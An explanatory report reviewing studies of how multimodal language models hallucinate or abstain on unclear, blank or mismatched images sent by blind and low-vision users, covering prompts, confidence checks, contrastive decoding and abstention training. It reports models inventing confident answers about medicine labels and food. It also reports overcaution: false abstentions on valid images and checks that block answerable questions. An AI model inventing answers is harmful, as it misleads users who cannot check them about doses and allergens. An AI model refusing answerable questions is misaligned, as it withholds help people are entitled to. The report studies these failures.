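Datasets can't show how often people now ask about unclear pictures, or what they do with the answers. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app modelled on Seeing AI, Microsoft's description service. Each participant used it for two weeks between October and December 2024. The app ran on a fixed version of GPT-4o and described each photograph in one sentence, after which users could ask questions. The researchers checked the results of 551 uses.

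Of the first descriptions, 91.8% contained no hallucination, but the answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, the model answered 56.6% correctly and abstained on 10.8%, and 22.2% of its replies contained false information. That share was 34.6% for questions that asked it to read text. Errors such as a dose of 100 mg in place of 200 mg, or a wrong cooking time, were hard to notice. The pattern resembles the Ghost-100 results, in which requests for a specific value led to more inventions than questions about whether something was there, though a single sentence also leaves less room for error than a conversation.

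The model declined to read text mainly when it treated the content as sensitive, and it did so inconsistently. It refused one participant's question about eye color but transcribed another's letter about salary payments in full. When text was unreadable, it still attempted confident-sounding answers. A user who had seen only privacy refusals would have had no reason to take a fluent answer as a sign that the photograph was clear.

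The published error rates leave out 77 of the 626 questions participants asked. These were presumably the ones the researchers judged unanswerable because the photograph was too blurred, taken from too close or missing the relevant part. These questions are the most relevant to this report, but the paper does not break down the replies to them.

All the participants already used such apps, and the researchers asked them not to base critical decisions on the answers. Some contributed 5 entries and others up to 62. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than of how often a typical user encounters them. The researchers know exactly which model gave each answer, an advantage over reports about commercial services, whose providers can replace the underlying model at any time.

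### How users discover errors

Participants rated the answers 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction, although more than a fifth of the follow-up answers were partly or wholly false. Low ratings usually came from participants who could check the answer independently. One asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mold and got the answer no, but a friend nearby could see the mold. Another found out while boarding a plane that the app had misread a seat number.

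Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States in March 2025, and some described errors they had discovered. One respondent was given the name of a medicine they knew they had never had. Another was told that a can of pears contained peaches, to which someone in the household was severely allergic. Others check answers by touch or smell, or ask a sighted person. But more than half of the respondents rarely or never checked product descriptions with anyone, and 45% said they mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read a medicine label.

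Many errors leave no such clue. In an experiment by Hong and Kacorri, cited by Garg and colleagues, blind participants using a prototype to recognise food items caught only about half of its mistakes, even after several attempts. A study of automatic captions for social media pictures by MacLeod and colleagues (2017) suggests one reason. According to Huh and colleagues' summary, when a caption didn't fit its context, people often filled in details to reconcile the two instead of suspecting an error.

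Huh and colleagues found the same trust when they asked 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate replies from GPT-4V, Gemini and the human describers. The blind raters found all three about equally plausible, with an average of 0.84 out of 1, but sighted raters who could see the pictures judged Gemini's replies significantly less correct than the others. The blind raters' scores were similar partly because GPT-4V and the human describers often expressed uncertainty about poor photographs, which lowered trust in their replies, while Gemini seldom expressed any.

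Users can also compare several answers. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, propose showing users how descriptions of the same picture vary, to help them judge how far to rely on the descriptions. Disagreement is a useful warning, as with the kidney beans, which four models identified as four different products, only one of them correctly. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly when a picture is unclear, because models with similar biases can make the same guess. Three of the four models given the cropped pack of Sprite identified it as Pepsi.

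Surveys have the same problem, since people can report only the errors they have noticed. Garg and colleagues' respondents rated missing information as the most frequent fault (3.82 on a six-point scale) and completely invented descriptions as the least frequent (2.66). That could be the true order, or it could be that plausible inventions are harder to notice than the absence of a detail the user asked for, such as a flavour. The respondents had to be regular users of AI description tools, which excluded anyone who had given up on them after a bad error, and more than 80% had a university degree.

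### A refusal, a guess or advice on retaking the picture

None of these studies had users compare the three replies side by side and say which they preferred, so users' preferences have to be inferred.

A bare refusal to describe an image seems to be the least useful response. In their captioning study, Gurari and colleagues cite earlier work in which many blind people preferred an inaccurate description to none. That preference is understandable for a picture on social media, but it may not extend to medicine, and the people who expressed it may have underestimated how often descriptions were wrong. Garg and colleagues' respondents asked above all for accuracy and precision, and one mentioned medicine. The harm an error could do probably matters more than whether users generally prefer guesses or refusals.

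Blind raters in Huh and colleagues' study found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photographs repetitive and unnecessary, except when the remarks explained why it couldn't answer. Hedging every reply would have the same fault, because users could no longer use the hedges to tell doubtful answers from safe ones.

Advice on retaking the photograph is the most constructive reply, provided that the user can follow it. Two-thirds of those who answered Garg and colleagues' question about the hardest step named taking a good photograph, and most respondents usually needed two or three attempts. Seeing AI beeps to guide the camera; 14 people praised this feature and 27 had negative or mixed experiences. For Be My AI, which can tell users to take a new picture or ask whether it is in focus, 26 of 47 comments were positive. A common complaint was that the app said a photograph was bad without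 explaining how to improve it. One respondent said, "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why a rejected photograph wasn't good enough.

*Feedback is Needed for Retakes* (2022) describes a network, trained on Chiu and colleagues' labels, that predicts whether a photograph is unrecognisable and which of the six flaws it has. The app can then name the flaw in its message. But the check doesn't use the question, so the app will sometimes request a new picture unnecessarily.

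*Right this way* (2024) makes the advice depend on the question. Given a photograph and a question, the model must choose among moving the frame left, right, up or down, leaving it as it is because the question is already answerable, and reporting that reframing won't help. If someone asks for the expiry date and the photograph cuts it off at the right edge, the correct output is "right", even if the rest of the packet is sharp. The method addresses poor framing, the most common flaw in the VizWiz photographs, but has no instruction for correcting blur or darkness, or for turning the packet over.

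Respondents wanted guidance on light, distance and angle before and during the shot. Some couldn't hold a camera steady or aim it precisely because of other disabilities. Garg and colleagues conclude that developers should improve the models first and not leave the work to users. They also recommend partial abstention, in which a model withholds only the details that vary across its repeated descriptions of a photograph. For someone who can't take a sharper photograph, the most useful answer may be one that identifies a can of beans and its brand but reports that the variety is unreadable.

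## Trials of instructions, checks and decoding changes without retraining

A developer who wants an existing model to say that a label is unreadable doesn't have to retrain it. The easiest change is to add a sentence to the prompt. The developer can also add a separate check that withholds doubtful answers, or change the rule for selecting each word of the output.

### Instructions to refuse

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested such sentences on three open models. They used 900 questions about 176 pictures from MoHoBench, a set of questions that can't be answered from their pictures. The evidence instruction was to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. The general instruction was to refuse whatever "should not be answered". The harm instruction was to refuse only dangerous requests and answer the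 rest normally. None of the questions was dangerous, so the harm instruction tested whether extra text alone would change the replies.

The table shows how often each model refused. Where there are two figures, the first is with the instruction before the question and the second is with it after.

| Model | No instruction | Evidence | General | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9%, 33.3% | 55.3%, 47.0% | 27.1%, 24.2% |
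| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4%, 57.3% | 57.4%, 45.0% | 32.9%, 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0%, 79.9% | 56.2%, 62.0% | 33.1%, 32.3% |

The evidence instruction raised refusal by 19 to 45 percentage points. The harm instruction had a much smaller effect and slightly lowered refusal in Qwen, so the meaning of the added sentence mattered more than its presence.

Refusals also depended on where the instruction was placed, not only on the evidence in the picture. Moving the evidence instruction after the question made Qwen refuse more often and both InternVL models refuse less often. Many individual outcomes changed in each direction, so the net changes were smaller. In the smallest model, refusal fell by 7.6 points because 12.6% of the questions went from refusal to answer and 5.0% went the other way. Across all the models and instructions, moving the instruction switched the outcome for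 14–24% of the questions.

MoHoBench is a poor substitute for a test on blurred photographs. Of its 900 questions, 305 are subjective or philosophical, 222 need context from outside the picture, 188 rest on a false premise and 185 describe their subject too vaguely. The evidence instruction raised InternVL3-8B's refusal rate on the philosophical questions from 3% to 52%, but this does not show whether the model would decline to read an illegible label. Huh and colleagues' trial with blind people's photographs is closer to that case, and a similar instruction in that trial also caused many more false abstentions.

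#### Training and steering the same models

Suresh and colleagues compared the instructions with two stronger interventions on the same models. They first trained copies of the models on 10,000 examples, using either sample replies (supervised fine-tuning) or preference methods, which learn from pairs of better and worse replies. With no instruction in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning raised refusal to 88–95%, and ORPO, which combines both kinds of training, raised it to 84–94%. DPO, a widely used preference method, raised it to 89% in Qwen but only to 31% in InternVL3-8B. SimPO, a simpler related method, made little difference.

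Many of the refusals included an attempt to answer. A reply might explain that a label can't be read and then name the soup anyway. Up to 33% of a trained model's replies were mixed in this way, compared with about 5% at most for the original models under the same prompts. A user who hears such a reply still receives the invented detail, and a grader that looks only for refusal phrases would count it as a success.

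The other intervention, steering, changes a model's activations while it runs. The researchers averaged the activations for questions that the model had refused of its own accord and subtracted the average for questions it had answered. They added the resulting direction $v$ to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Refusal rose in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1 to 15 points. A random direction of the same size had no such effect, nor did one built from shuffled labels.

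None of the trained or steered models refused to describe a picture, and their accuracy on a general test hardly changed, which rules out blanket refusal. But almost any picture can be described, so this control would not detect a model that had begun to decline specific questions it could answer, such as which room a dim photograph shows.

#### A strong clause and a second opinion

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) introduces MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 items. Some are based on science and technology questions from MMMU and the rest on long documents. The researchers made nearly half of the items unanswerable by masking, blurring or darkening the picture, hiding pages, corrupting figures or rewriting the question.

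Three models received an ordinary prompt, then the same prompt with a strong abstention clause that spelled out consequences for wrong answers. In a third arrangement, the models received the ordinary prompt, and a second agent checked each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". The table gives results for the MMMU items. The false abstention rates are approximations calculated from the published overall rates.

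| Model | Arrangement | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary prompt | 1.2% | 0% | 60.7% |
| | Strong clause | 41.7% | 5% | 59.7% |
| | Second agent | 82.9% | 50% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary prompt | 4.9% | 1% | 68.3% |
| | Strong clause | 37.2% | 11% | 61.8% |
| | Second agent | 61.7% | 22% | 53.6% |
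| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Ordinary prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 50.0% |
| | Strong clause | 18.2% | 2% | 47.3% |
| | Second agent | 56.2% | 29% | 36.0% |

The strong clause worked well for Claude. Correct abstentions rose while false ones stayed near 5%, so the model was not simply refusing more often. Madhusudhan and colleagues infer that models have signals of uncertainty that they don't use under an ordinary prompt. GPT-5 also improved but lost more accuracy on answerable questions than Claude did. Its loss was 6.5 points, although the paper gives the general loss as 1–5%.

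The second agent caught far more unanswerable questions, but with Claude it also blocked about half of the answerable ones. Letting the two agents go back and forth for up to three rounds did not consistently improve results.

Asking Claude to state what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer worked better than either on these items. Claude abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and answered 64.3% of the answerable ones correctly. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning had left abstention at 1.6%, so the gain came from directing the reasoning at the evidence. On long documents, accuracy on answerable questions was 46.4% with this instruction, compared with 67.3% under the ordinary prompt.

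Claude's abstention rate varied widely with the type of damage. With the strong clause and step-by-step reasoning, it abstained on 78.5% of the MMMU questions rewritten to ask for something the picture could not provide. It abstained on 43.3% of those whose picture was covered with bars, darkened to a fifteenth of its brightness or heavily blurred, and on 26.2% of those whose picture was cropped, masked in places or partly covered by a grey overlay. The two picture groups had only 60 and 80 questions, so the gap between them is uncertain. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that extreme darkness is a visible warning, while a partly masked picture leaves fragments from which the model tries to reconstruct an answer. If this explanation is right, an instruction will help least with a label that is half in the frame, and bad framing is the most common flaw in blind people's photographs.

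A user's wording can also work against the developer's instruction. Insistent prompts often made models invent more in the Ghost-100 experiments, and GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing charts more often when told to output only an integer.

### Checks that withhold an answer

A check leaves the model's answer as it is and decides whether the user should see it. Two quantities describe how well this works. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, brought them to questions about images from older work on classifiers that can reject an input. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

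$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $g_i$ is 1 if the system answers question $i$ and 0 if it abstains, and $\ell_i$ is the error in the answer, from 0 for a correct answer to 1 for a wrong one.

Suppose blind users send 200 photographs of labels. The label is readable in 140 of them, and the model reads 120 of those correctly. The other 60 photographs are unreadable, and any answer about them counts as wrong, even a lucky guess. A check rejects 54 of the unreadable photographs and 14 of the readable ones, 12 of which the model would have read correctly.

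| | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, correct answer | 120 | 108 |
| Readable, wrong answer | 20 | 18 |
| Unreadable, answered anyway | 60 | 6 |
| Answer withheld | 0 | 68 |
| Coverage | 100% | 66% |
| Risk | 40% | 18% |

Wrong answers fall from 80 out of 200 to 24 out of 132. Of those 24, 18 are about readable photographs, so even a perfect legibility check would not prevent most of the remaining errors.

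The share of unnecessary requests also depends on how many photographs are unreadable. Chiu and colleagues found 14.8% of the VizWiz photographs unrecognisable, or about 30 in every 200. Out of 200 such photographs, a check with the same error rates would reject 27 unreadable ones and 17 readable ones. Nearly two in five of its requests for a new picture would be unnecessary, compared with about one in five in the first example.

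Whether the check is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Whitehead and colleagues propose a score called Effective Reliability, which gives up to 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-c$ for an entirely wrong answer. In the example, the total is $120 - 80c$ without the check and $108 - 24c$ with it, so the check gives a higher score when $c$ is more than about 0.21. A wrong answer about a medicine label surely warrants a larger penalty than that.

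#### Image-quality filters

An image-quality filter can detect blank frames without a language model, using a few lines of code to check whether all the pixels have nearly the same value. Blur is harder to filter because whether it matters depends on the question, and the filter assesses only the image. The quality programs that Chiu and colleagues tried couldn't even pick out the unrecognisable photographs.

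Whitehead and colleagues trained a small network, the Selector, to predict from different inputs whether a model's answer was right. With only the picture, it could not keep the risk at 10% or below for any share of the questions. At 10% risk, it reached 34% coverage with only the question and 56% with the picture, the question, the answer and the model's combined representation. The test set consists mostly of ordinary, clear photographs, so image quality gives little indication of whether an answer is wrong. A picture-only filter should do better when many photographs are unreadable, but this result is a good reason not to rely on one to catch errors in general.

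#### Matching the picture to the question

Another kind of check measures whether the picture fits the question. A model such as CLIP converts both into vectors, and the system rejects pairs with low similarity. This should catch a travel expense report attached to a question about a film. It is unlikely to catch an X-ray of the wrong patient, or the front of a packet when the question is about cooking instructions on the back, because both images match the topic of the question. A moderately blurred photograph of a medicine bottle may still match a question about medicine. Ahmed and colleagues compared eight detectors with a model trained to decline, and the next section gives the results.

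#### Confidence thresholds

With a confidence threshold, the system answers only if the model is sure enough. The simplest version measures confidence by the probability the model gives its most likely answer. Whitehead and colleagues tried this on four models. The most accurate, CLIP-ViL, was right about 70% of the time when it answered every question. To keep the risk at 1%, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions. Recalibrating its probabilities raised this to 12.4%, and the Selector raised it to 15.7%. A perfect check would have allowed 65.7%. At a risk of 10%, the methods all answered between 54% and 56% of the questions.

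With a 100-point penalty for each wrong answer, CLIP-ViL without a check averaged −21.6 points per question. With the Selector, it averaged +0.08 but answered only 11% of the questions.

These models are old, but newer ones have similar trouble. Madhusudhan and colleagues tried several measures of confidence on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- Claude rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. Treating only the lowest rating as an abstention caught 5.5% of the unanswerable MMMU questions. Raising the threshold caught up to 58.9%, but at a disproportionate cost in correct answers.
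- The researchers sampled ten answers and abstained if none had a majority. This caught 17.3%, and the combined score for answering and abstaining was worse than chance.
- Claude estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The best threshold caught 84.9% but left only 29.3% of the answerable questions correctly answered.

They chose the thresholds for the first and third measures on the test questions, so a real system would probably do somewhat worse. The result for sampled answers fits the earlier worry that a model with one default guess will repeat it. Ratings worked much better on the document items, catching 76.6% overall and 96.4% of cases with a blurred figure at the best threshold.

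A more basic problem with using a threshold on unclear pictures is that a model can be more confident about a black frame than about a blurred desk, as the keyboard example showed. The threshold may then let through the answer that has no evidence behind it. A developer could avoid this by testing for blank frames first, but that test would not catch an unrelated picture or an illegible label.

A threshold also has to suit the pictures people send. Whitehead and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on one part of their dataset kept the risk close to its target on another part. But according to *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, a 2023 follow-up, such thresholds don't carry over to unfamiliar kinds of data. A threshold set on clear photographs may therefore allow far more errors on blurred ones.

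### Subtracting what the model would guess

Contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses words. In visual contrastive decoding, which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, the model processes the picture twice, once as it is and once with heavy noise added. The noisy copy should reveal what the model would guess without good evidence. For each candidate word $w$, the method combines the two scores:

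$$s(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w \mid v) - \alpha\,z(w \mid v').$$

Here $z$ is the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), $v$ is the picture, $v'$ is the noisy copy, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, usually 1. A further rule, the plausibility constraint, removes any word whose probability given the original picture is less than a tenth of the most likely word's.

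In this example, a caption begins "A desk with a monitor and a", and the next word must be "keyboard" or "lamp". The desk has a lamp but no keyboard. The scores below are made up.

| Original picture | Scores with the original (keyboard, lamp) | Scores with the noisy copy | Corrected scores | Probability of "keyboard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.2, 0.2 | 1.8, 2.8 | 62% before, 27% after |
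| Blurred | 2.1, 0.3 | 2.2, 0.2 | 2.0, 0.4 | 86% before, 83% after |
| Blank | 2.2, 0.2 | 2.2, 0.2 | 2.2, 0.2 | 88% before, 88% after |

In the clear picture, the lamp's score drops sharply when noise hides it, so the correction favours the lamp. The blurred picture is already much like its noisy copy, so there is little to subtract. With the blank picture there is no difference, so the correction leaves the guess unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general condition in *CONCOR*: the correction helps one word against another only if the first word's score drops more than the second's between the original and the copy.

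The last row is idealised. Adding noise to a black frame produces speckles, and the model may score words differently for speckles than for plain black. The correction would then shift the answer for reasons unrelated to a desk.

Contrastive decoding could even suppress a correct reply that the image is unclear. Suppose "unclear" is a third candidate in the blurred case, with a score of 1.5 for the original and 3.0 for the noisy copy, which is more visibly spoiled. Its corrected score is $2 \times 1.5 - 3.0 = 0$, and its probability among the three words falls from 32% to 10%. Subtracting the noisy copy's scores penalises "unclear" because the noise makes that word more likely. If the word has less than a tenth of the top word's probability, the plausibility constraint removes it. This is a prediction from the formula, and it applies only to models that score words like "unclear" higher for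 the noisy copy.

#### Results on clear pictures

Leng and colleagues reported higher POPE accuracy for all three models they tested, by up to 5.8 points. The table shows the precision and recall behind the gains, for POPE's hardest version on MSCOCO photographs. The last column is calculated from the other published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects falsely reported |
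|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.0%, then 80.9% | 73%, then 83% | 15%, then 22% |
| Qwen-VL | 82.3%, then 84.3% | 73%, then 82% | 8%, then 14% |
| InstructBLIP | 75.8%, then 79.6% | 79%, then 79% | 27%, then 20% |

The method made two of the three models invent more objects, which is the error it was meant to reduce. Their accuracy still rose because they said "yes" more often and so missed fewer real objects. The third model, InstructBLIP, invented fewer objects.

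*BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), a study of models compressed to save memory, suggests why. When given only the heavily corrupted copy, the model answered "yes" to just 0.3% of questions, so subtracting that copy's scores pushes the answer towards "yes". The result also undercuts the method's premise, at least for yes-or-no questions, that a noisy picture brings out invented objects.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already questioned the POPE results. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) then compared false and true "yes" answers from LLaVA-1.5. The contrastive decoding correction moved 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes", and by almost as much as it moved the true ones. Adding the same constant to every answer produced higher accuracy than any of the three contrastive methods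 they tested.

The plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding also helps explain the method's apparent gains in captioning. Researchers usually compare contrastive decoding with random sampling, but the constraint alone makes sampling more like greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, CHAIRs was 57.4% with sampling, 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding, 53.4% with the constraint alone and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Replacing the contrastive correction with random numbers of similar size gave 51.4%. A developer could therefore get a larger reduction in CHAIRs from greedy decoding, without running the model twice.

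#### Later variants

Chen and colleagues are more favourable to some of the later methods. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B 2,000 clear photographs and had it choose among five objects for each, only one of which was present. This format removes the advantage of answering "yes". They also left out the plausibility constraint. Accuracy was 71.1% with ordinary decoding.

| Method | How it produces the contrast | Accuracy |
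|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | Adds noise to the picture | 69.2% |
| ICD | Adds a misleading instruction | 77.5% |
| SID | Keeps only the least informative image tokens | 81.5% |
| AvisC | Alters image tokens according to attention | 83.1% |

Visual contrastive decoding corrected 62 wrong answers but made 100 right answers wrong. Tripling its strength lowered accuracy to 63.3%, while accuracy with AvisC rose to 87.2%. AvisC also improved accuracy in the other three models in the study, but ICD made both InstructBLIP models worse on these questions.

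Bendre and colleagues found no useful correction from SID or ICD, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies tested different tasks. A correction can help a model choose among five objects and still fail to make it answer "no" when asked about a single absent object. Captioning is closer to everyday use than either test, and none of the contrastive methods Bendre and colleagues tried beat greedy decoding on captions in any of three models.

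Other variants change the copy in ways that matter for unclear pictures. *Watch Closely* (2025) uses a blank image as the contrast. If the user's picture is the same blank image, the two sets of scores are identical and this part of the method has no effect, as in the last row of the keyboard table. *YARD* (2026) argues that removing the image completely produces generic guesses that may have little to do with the picture, and instead creates a weakened version inside the language model. *Mask What Matters* hides the most prominent objects, which presumably works less well when blur makes them hard to find.

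All of these methods need a usable original to contrast with the copy. According to *ClipTTT* (2026), contrastive methods reduce hallucination on clean pictures but don't explicitly address corrupted ones. *ClipTTT*'s own method does involve retraining, because it briefly trains the model on each incoming picture. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search*, tested a decoding method on noisy pictures. It uses information from local parts of the picture to guide the choice of words, needs no training, and reduced hallucination most when noise was heavy. This is encouraging for photographs that keep some detail, but it doesn't show that the model would report when no detail is left. A test of that would have to count statements that the picture is unclear as well as invented objects.

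Running the model on a second picture also takes time. *ClearSight* (2025) lists this as one of two main drawbacks of visual contrastive decoding. The other is less coherent text, because the method suppresses the language prior, which can make the model mention a keyboard whenever it describes a desk but also helps it write grammatical sentences.

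## Trials of training models to decline

After testing prompts and second agents, Madhusudhan and colleagues concluded that good abstention requires training, although they did not try it. The mathematical arguments also support training. If the training loss never covers a black frame, a developer can add black frames to the training data, along with the reply the model should give. OpenAI applied a similar idea when it trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content, but there is a much fuller public account of TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), which Ahmed and colleagues published in October 2026.

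### The two stages of TIDE

The first stage is meant to make it costly for a model to ignore the image. Take a question $q$ with its correct answer $a$, its proper image $v_0$ and several wrong images. The advantage of an image is how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer compared with a blank:

$$\mathcal{A}(v) = \log p(a \mid q, v) - \log p(a \mid q, \varnothing).$$

With $K$ images in total, the contrastive loss is the average of

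$$-\log \frac{\exp \mathcal{A}(v_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \exp \mathcal{A}(v_k)}.$$

A model that ignores images gives all of them the same advantage, so with five images its loss is $\log 5$, about 1.61. If the correct image has an advantage of 2 and the four wrong ones have 0, the loss falls to 0.43. Ahmed and colleagues prove that adding this term to the ordinary loss prevents a model that ignores images from being optimal, provided the images carry some information about the answers.

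In their main experiments, Ahmed and colleagues used a different first stage, which the proof doesn't cover. It trains only the projector, to match pictures to questions, by comparing the model's internal representation of the question with its representations of five candidate images, without using the answer. They also trained the contrast from the proof in a side experiment, and mirages stayed near their original level. The blank term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out of the fraction, and the loss still doesn't specify how the model should respond to a blank.

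The second stage deals with that directly. Each of 3,000 training questions appears in four versions:

- With its valid image, the target is the ordinary answer.
- With an all-black image, the target is "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank."
- With a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's chest X-ray, the target is a statement that the image does not show what the question asks about.
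- With an image from another domain, such as a scanned invoice, the target is the same statement.

Training uses the ordinary loss on these 12,000 examples and changes only small matrices added to the language model. The question is identical in all four versions, so the model can't use its wording to decide when to decline.

### Mirage rates after training

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 held-out questions from ten domains, including radiology, pathology, documents and video frames. Each question again appeared in four versions. They trained ten base models, three of them more than once with different random seeds, for 15 configurations in all. Before training, the models gave mirages on 45.0–88.2% of the blank and wrong images. After training, they did so on 2.9–18.1%.

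The researchers had already seen 712 of the test questions during earlier development work. On the other 288, the rates fell from 39.6–86.3% to 2.0–12.0%, so the improvement doesn't depend on the questions they had seen.

The average hides a large difference between kinds of image. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs:

| Input | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
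| Blank image | Mirage rate | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another domain | Mirage rate | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same domain | Mirage rate | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid image | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model can detect a black frame, and often an invoice attached to an X-ray question, without examining any detail. To reject the wrong X-ray, it has to work out whether the image fits the question, and it still answers about a quarter of the time. In all 15 configurations, mirages were least frequent on blanks and most frequent on same-domain images. The near-zero rate for blanks was measured on the same all-black image that the model saw in training, so a white frame or a photograph taken with a finger over the lens might be harder.

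The method carried over well to new subjects. When the researchers used only the second stage of training and left out one domain at a time, the mirage rate on the missing domain averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full method trained on all ten domains. On the separate MMStar benchmark, TIDE reduced mirages from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy stayed at about 56–57%. But MMStar's bad images were again blanks and swapped pictures, so these tests varied the subject far more than the type of defect.

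#### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.5 classified which replies were mirages. It read a caption of the image the model had received, so it could credit a reply that correctly described a wrong image. To check its classifications, two people labelled 420 replies without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.5 caught 95.7% of the replies that people labelled as mirages, but people agreed with only 60.4% of its mirage labels. The published rates are therefore probably too high, both before and after training.

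The five configurations in the check ranked in the same order under the human labels as under the judge's, so the direction of the improvement is fairly secure, though its exact size is less certain. Same-domain images were hard for people too. The annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 cases with blank images.

### Which training examples made the difference

The researchers then retrained the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different examples and tested each version on 500 development questions.

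| Training examples | All bad images | Blank | Same domain | Other domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and same-domain | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and other-domain | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
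| All four | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Generic refusals | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| LRV-Instruction | 73.9% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% |

Training on blank images eliminated hallucinations on blank images but barely reduced them on wrong images. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that has learned to decline to describe a black frame will also decline to read an illegible label.

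For the generic refusals, the researchers kept the valid images and attached questions that no image could answer. The model learned to refuse in response to the question, and it still answered when the image was bad. LRV-Instruction has a similar limitation, because its images are all valid. In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) also trained models to refuse the kind of question that Suresh and colleagues used, but the two controls in TIDE suggest that this training may not help with a blank or swapped image. A high refusal rate is not always a good sign. Of the 28 models that Zhu and colleagues tested before any such training, Llama 3.2 90B refused most often (55.3%) and scored lowest for helpfulness and for the reasons it gave.

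The 96.4% mirage rate after training on valid images alone may be partly due to the style of the training answers, most of which were only a few tokens long. Short answers leave a model less room to object. When the researchers told the untrained model to answer directly without explanation, its mirage rate also jumped, from 44.7% to 89.9%. After both stages of TIDE, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%, which is encouraging given how badly GPT-5.2 did when prompts restricted its output.

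The difficulty of the wrong images made little difference. Random wrong images gave a mirage rate of 5.8% and worked about as well as the deliberate mixture of same-domain and other-domain images.

#### The first stage may not be needed

The first stage alone, without a filter to reject doubtful inputs, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on the held-out test from 45.0% to 72.6%. On the development questions, the second stage alone had a mirage rate of 6.1% with 22.2% false abstention, while one run of both stages had a rate of 6.0% with 29.2% false abstention. When the researchers adjusted two runs of each version to at most 10% false abstention, the second stage alone had a slightly lower mirage rate than the two stages combined in both comparisons (9.3% against 10.3%, and 10.9% against 11.9%).

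The full method does better on MMStar, with 5.2% against 7.3%. The experiments across ten models can't resolve the question because none of them tested the second stage alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from the simple part of TIDE, which shows the model examples of bad images and tells it what to say. Ahmed and colleagues largely agree about the examples, though they still recommend both stages.

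### Valid images that the model declines

The main drawback was false abstention, and its rate was unpredictable. It ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in their random seed. The run with 3.5% false abstention had a mirage rate of 14.4%, and the run with 25.0% had a mirage rate of 5.8%. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

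Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often requests include bad images. If 20 of every 1,000 requests had a blank or wrong image, in the same mixture as the test, training would prevent about 7 mirages and add about 120 false abstentions at the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A hospital might accept that if staff can review each refusal in seconds, but users of a general chatbot probably wouldn't.

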